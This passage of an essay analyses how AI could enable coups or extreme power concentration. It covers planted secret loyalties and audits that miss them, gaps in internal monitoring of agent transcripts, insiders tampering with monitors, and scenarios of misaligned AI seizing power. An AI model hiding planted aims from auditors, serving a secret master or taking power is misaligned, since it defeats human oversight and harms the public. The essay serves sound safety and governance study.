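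These objections are strongest while people still run and enforce the system. Gunitsky says that AI will need engineers "at least for the foreseeable future", but also mentions a prominent AI researcher who expected AI to become fully autonomous soon. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI will be able to do the engineers' work. If they are right, the engineers lose their leverage, and the ruler has to decide whether to trust the AI instead.

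Filan thought that doubts about the model's loyalty might deter a plotter. A company that builds a secretly loyal model has shown that a model can hide its aims, so it should worry that the model is hiding aims of its own and will keep the power it wins. Even a plotter who was 95 per cent confident in the model would be taking a one-in-twenty risk of helping AI take over, and the heads of AI companies already have comfortable lives to lose.

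Davidson was not convinced. Knowing that a model can deceive doesn't give the company reason to think it is inclined to. A model that has learned to pass outside auditors' tests with coaching from many AI researchers might still be unable to cheat a more sophisticated test that the company keeps private. And if the company has already accepted some risk of misalignment by deploying the model, training it to be loyal to the chief executive may not add much risk.

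Filan replied that a plotter must not only make the model loyal but also spread it further and faster than the company otherwise would, especially in the armed forces, which increases the danger if the model is misaligned. Davidson agreed and said this offered some hope, but expected companies to deploy their models widely anyway. Fear of misalignment would therefore restrain a cautious chief executive but do little to stop one who was already confident enough to deploy the model everywhere.

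### Whether a coup is the right picture

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report with two others, has since described to 80,000 Hours how power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In Hadshar's scenario, the United States still holds elections. People are getting rich, and they vote for whichever candidate offers the nicest material benefits. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people hear and believe. Qureshi, the interviewer, summarises the worry as whether elections will continue to matter at all. Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries to work at human speed would restrain people with vast, fast AI workforces.

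Power is far less concentrated today than in this scenario. Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, that no company earns even 1 per cent of the world's GDP and that over two billion people live in electoral democracies. The oligarchs would need a much larger share of the economy than any company has now, and the scenario depends on AI giving them that share.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of human control that no one plans. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people only because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes more competitive than people at one task after another, companies and governments come under pressure to use it, and those that refuse lose out to rivals that use it.

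Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters could fail to stop the process even if they noticed it, because the pressures behind it spread from one part of society to another. Voters might try to use the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence both the state and public opinion. This doesn't establish that resistance would fail, since people have often used political power against rich industries, and the paper's case rests more on incentives than on any example of the whole process.

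In Hadshar's scenario a few people end up in charge, while in Kulveit and colleagues' account perhaps nobody does. The difference affects which estimates apply. Davidson's 10 per cent estimate covers coups, so it would leave out Hadshar's oligarchs if they never broke the law. The 23 per cent estimate would include them if there were fewer than 25 of them, but would leave out a future in which no human group has control.

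An executive coup could look much like Hadshar's scenario for most of its course. Davidson told Filan that a president with a loyal robot army would probably use as little force as possible, because restraint would help preserve the appearance of legitimacy. The president would ignore one check after another, send drones to clear a protest, and dismiss or jail anyone who refused to go along. Oligarchs who already decided everything that mattered would have even less reason to use force, and soldiers might never receive an order they could recognise as part of a coup.

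## Whether the proposed safeguards would work

### Rules, enforcement and shared power

Davidson and colleagues propose three overlapping classes of safeguard. Rules for the use of AI mainly defend against singular loyalty. Technical measures enforce the rules and make a secret loyalty harder to plant and easier to find. Giving power to several actors prevents exclusive access and lets outsiders check whether a project is following the rules. All three would have to be in place by the time AI can really help with a coup.

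Forethought's proposed rules would go into model specs and into contracts between AI companies and governments. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. Planting a secret loyalty in an AI system may not be illegal, so the rules would have to forbid it separately. No one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto. Armies should also develop their systems with AI from several independent projects, so that a secret loyalty in one project's AI could not spread to all of them.

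Companies already train models to refuse harmful requests and could train them to refuse to help with coups. But a single request made as part of a coup may look innocent, because lobbying is legal and engineers have to find software flaws before fixing them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to log how people use their models and look for patterns afterwards. They also want alignment audits to check whether a model has hidden objectives, preferably carried out by outsiders who can examine its internals, training data and code history.

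Security would have to hold against a company's most senior executives. Different human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and several people could be required to approve any use of a model without guardrails. Copies of the finished model's digital fingerprint, stored in several places, would reveal later tampering.

Companies would also tell their own employees, government officials and legislators from all major parties what their internal models can do, who is using them and with how much computing power. Sharing access to the models is riskier than sharing information, because it could give terrorists or hostile states dangerous capabilities. Davidson and colleagues would handle each type of capability differently.

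| Capability | Who should have it | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing development and use | Too dangerous to share widely |
| Cyber | At first only those securing critical systems, especially in AI projects and the armed forces | Several parties watch for anyone exploiting flaws instead of fixing them |
| AI research | Employees and auditors | Nobody can then create a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect |
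| Strategy | Usually the public; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Nobody gains an overwhelming advantage |

These distinctions are hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which may be good at both strategy and hacking. A company that wanted to share only the model's strategic skill would have to rely on the model to refuse hacking requests.

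In June 2026 Cotra proposed two legal requirements for AI companies. They would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them to do otherwise. A third party would verify that companies met both requirements.

Compulsory sale would end the head start that internal deployment gives insiders, but it conflicts with the advice in the table. A company with a model that was very good at hacking couldn't use it to secure its own systems without offering it to everyone. Exempting guardrail-free versions from the requirement would leave insiders with an advantage, while including them would let anybody buy one. A reader of Cotra's essay thought it more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the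 companies and decide what their AI is aligned to, which rules that bind only companies would not prevent.

### Whether leaders could remove the safeguards

A president or chief executive powerful enough to attempt a coup may also be powerful enough to remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues accept this for some safeguards but think that removing others would require somebody else's consent. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their ability to see what a project is doing. A leader will also find it harder to justify scrapping a measure if it takes researchers little time.

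Forethought expects many plotters to be opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. This is its best reply, because it holds even if the safeguards can be removed. An executive who has to dismantle an audit team before building a secret loyalty into an AI system must do something colleagues will notice, and must decide to do it while a coup is still a remote prospect.

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government has tested the reply about suppliers' terms. Anthropic sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic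 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

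The government did not rewrite Anthropic's terms, so the claim by Davidson and colleagues still holds, but it is less reassuring than it seemed. A government that dislikes one company's terms can penalise that company and buy from a competitor with looser ones. Having several suppliers protects an army against secret loyalties but makes it easier to switch in this way. The government's argument also has some merit, because an army that fears secret loyalties should worry about a supplier's influence over its weapons, even when the supplier wants to use that influence to prevent abuses. Terms that the law required of every supplier would be harder to avoid, but a legislature would have to be willing to impose them.

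### What an AI should do when the law is unclear

Training AI to follow the law assumes that it is clear what the law requires. Filan was only 90 per cent sure that the US Air Force is constitutional, since the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force. He also worried that AI could make countries too stable. The United States exists because part of another state illegally broke away, which an army of law-abiding robots might have prevented.

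Davidson conceded that even a nuanced version of the rule might lock in too much. If California illegally declared independence today with the support of most of the country, a power struggle would settle the matter. If the government had already automated its army, the machines' training would determine which side they supported, even if nobody had considered such a case when training them.

Davidson suggested that an AI could follow the ruling it predicts the Supreme Court would make if the judges were acting in good faith. Without that condition, a court that had joined a coup could get the robots to join too. Filan thought good faith would be hard to define. Davidson answered that the law already relies on vague standards such as reasonable judgment, and that AI can apply them much as people do. This seems right for ordinary disputes, but in a constitutional crisis each side accuses the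 other of bad faith, and the outcome could depend on how the developer had taught the model to judge who is acting in good faith.

Anthropic's constitution relies on the model's judgment of what is legitimate, so it can cover acts that are dangerous but legal. It counts a takeover by a group of humans, including Anthropic's own employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, quotes the constitution's instruction that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The instruction compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

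Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is written for the company's general-access models, and it acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the constitution doesn't address who must approve changes, so nothing in it would stop an executive from deleting the passage on power. An article in Lawfare adds that models remain opaque even to their developers, so nobody can confirm a model's character by reading its constitution.

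OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) opposes AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". But OpenAI also wants its models to follow a chain of command, made up of the Model Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people disagree with the result. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes its subject as the models that power the company's products, which doesn't clearly cover a research model that only staff use.

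In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Opposite orders from a president and a court would be a difficult case, because a model can't be faithful to both.

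### Whether an audit would find a secret loyalty

A model spec cannot prevent a coup if somebody has trained the model to ignore the spec and hide that it does so. Davidson and colleagues wanted research on detecting such training to build on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a planted objective. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

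Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator built on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

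The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. Success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been trained in, averaging 51.3 per cent across the tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Tools for examining a model's internals helped with some groups but were never as effective as the best ways of questioning it.

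These rates probably overstate how well the investigator would do in practice, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their narrowly trained models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerges more diffusely. A stronger investigator, however, might do much better.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that testing a model from the outside mostly missed a secret loyalty they had planted in it, while screening the training data detected it. This supports giving auditors that data as well as the model. But *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that inspecting the content of training data is not enough by itself, and that an insider might also tamper with the monitoring systems. It recommends strict controls on access to training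 for everyone, including executives, and evaluation tools that come from someone other than the supplier being evaluated.

Davidson told Filan that researchers had mostly studied misalignment that arises by accident. He suggested that it would be more useful to run experiments that pit a defender against an attacker who is trying to hide a loyalty in a model, and to vary what each can see and change. Companies could then arrange their security so that the defender reliably wins. Davidson also suggested storing a secure copy of each model for later testing, and Filan proposed having chips check that the company is still running the same model.

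*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that secret loyalties should still be easier to catch than accidental misalignment. A loyalty has to serve somebody, and few people are plausible candidates. The essay estimates about 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 counting every technical insider with access to training, so auditors could test for each in turn. Catching one loyalty may also identify the culprit, who can then be kept away from the next model, though this would help little if the culprit were a head of state.

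### Oversight inside the companies

Unlike audits, which examine the model, logs could reveal who is giving it orders. But companies already generate far more logs than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

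The LessWrong essay suggests that defenders could reduce their work by concentrating on what people write to AI systems that do research. Anyone who wants these systems to plant a loyalty has to tell them to, probably in plain language. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper, calls for tamper-proof logs, programmes to detect insider threats, and a centre through which developers and national security agencies would share intelligence about attacks. Logs would help against a rogue engineer, but they would work against a chief executive only if somebody outside that executive's control read them. A centre run by the government would be a poor defence against a president.

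Employees are another source of warning. Filan asked whether a worried engineer might quietly train a model to refuse to help with coups. Davidson was uneasy about this because it closely resembles planting a secret loyalty, and preferred that employees decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle.

Companies and lawmakers have begun to pay attention to internal deployment. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review could catch a secret loyalty before the model helps build its successors, if the reviewers look for one. But OpenAI imposed the requirement on itself and could withdraw it.

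California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to send a state office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a plan to seize power quietly could fall outside that definition. Pistillo and colleagues want a common federal standard for reporting how much research, review and decision-making companies have handed to AI. They worry mainly about AI escaping human control, but the same figures would show when few people at a company were still in a position to object to a plot.

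### One project or several

Most of these measures would also reduce the risk of AI takeover. Davidson told Filan that preventing AI takeover and preventing a small group from seizing power conflict mainly over whether to merge frontier AI development into one project. How much to give up for either aim depends partly on how bad each outcome would be.

A commenter on Davidson's announcement of the report argued that preventing coups could do harm. If AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value and has a 20 per cent chance of happening, the expected loss is 20 per cent of that value. If human takeover would destroy only 10 per cent, a human coup that came first and ended the race to build AI would remove the risk of AI takeover and halve the expected loss.

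Finnveden replied that the two risks are correlated. The leader of a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power, and can't easily use people to monitor them because most people oppose the coup. Misaligned systems could then very easily take power for themselves. If the leader is still in charge afterwards, the AI was probably well aligned, and AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

If a coup prevented no AI takeovers, the 20 per cent loss would remain and the coup would add a 10 per cent loss in the other 80 per cent of cases, for a total of 28 per cent. On the commenter's figures, a coup would have to prevent about 44 per cent of AI takeovers to break even. A coup also wouldn't end a close race between countries. Davidson rejects the premise too, having argued that one person taking over the world might be worse than AI doing so. Finnveden did agree that anyone who accepts the premise should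 check how each safeguard affects the risk of AI takeover.

Keeping several projects level with one another is the safeguard most likely to fail that check. Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves companies less time to align and control their systems, and that the balance would be hard to engineer. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a single project could ease the race, invest more in safety and guard its models better against theft. They still advise against one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They argue that nobody outside the project would have the skill to audit its models, and that its own audits would be unreliable because the AI systems doing them might share the hidden loyalty the audits were meant to detect. The project would also have no competitors pushing it to share its best systems.

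Davidson told Filan that two companies would provide much of the protection. They could train their systems separately and have them audit each other. One company's AI might control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. This works because a plotter who has compromised one company has probably not compromised the other. But according to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, one company will more likely than not pull ahead of the rest, which would leave no comparable company to check it.

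Davidson thought a carefully designed single project could be safer than the present arrangement, because so little now constrains company leaders or a president who demands AI without guardrails. He thought several regulated projects would be safer still. Davidson and colleagues would have legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries oversee a single project, divide authority among its senior officials, and let several organisations sell access to its systems. The executive branch has already refused to accept one supplier's restrictions, so Congress would probably have to impose these conditions before the project began.
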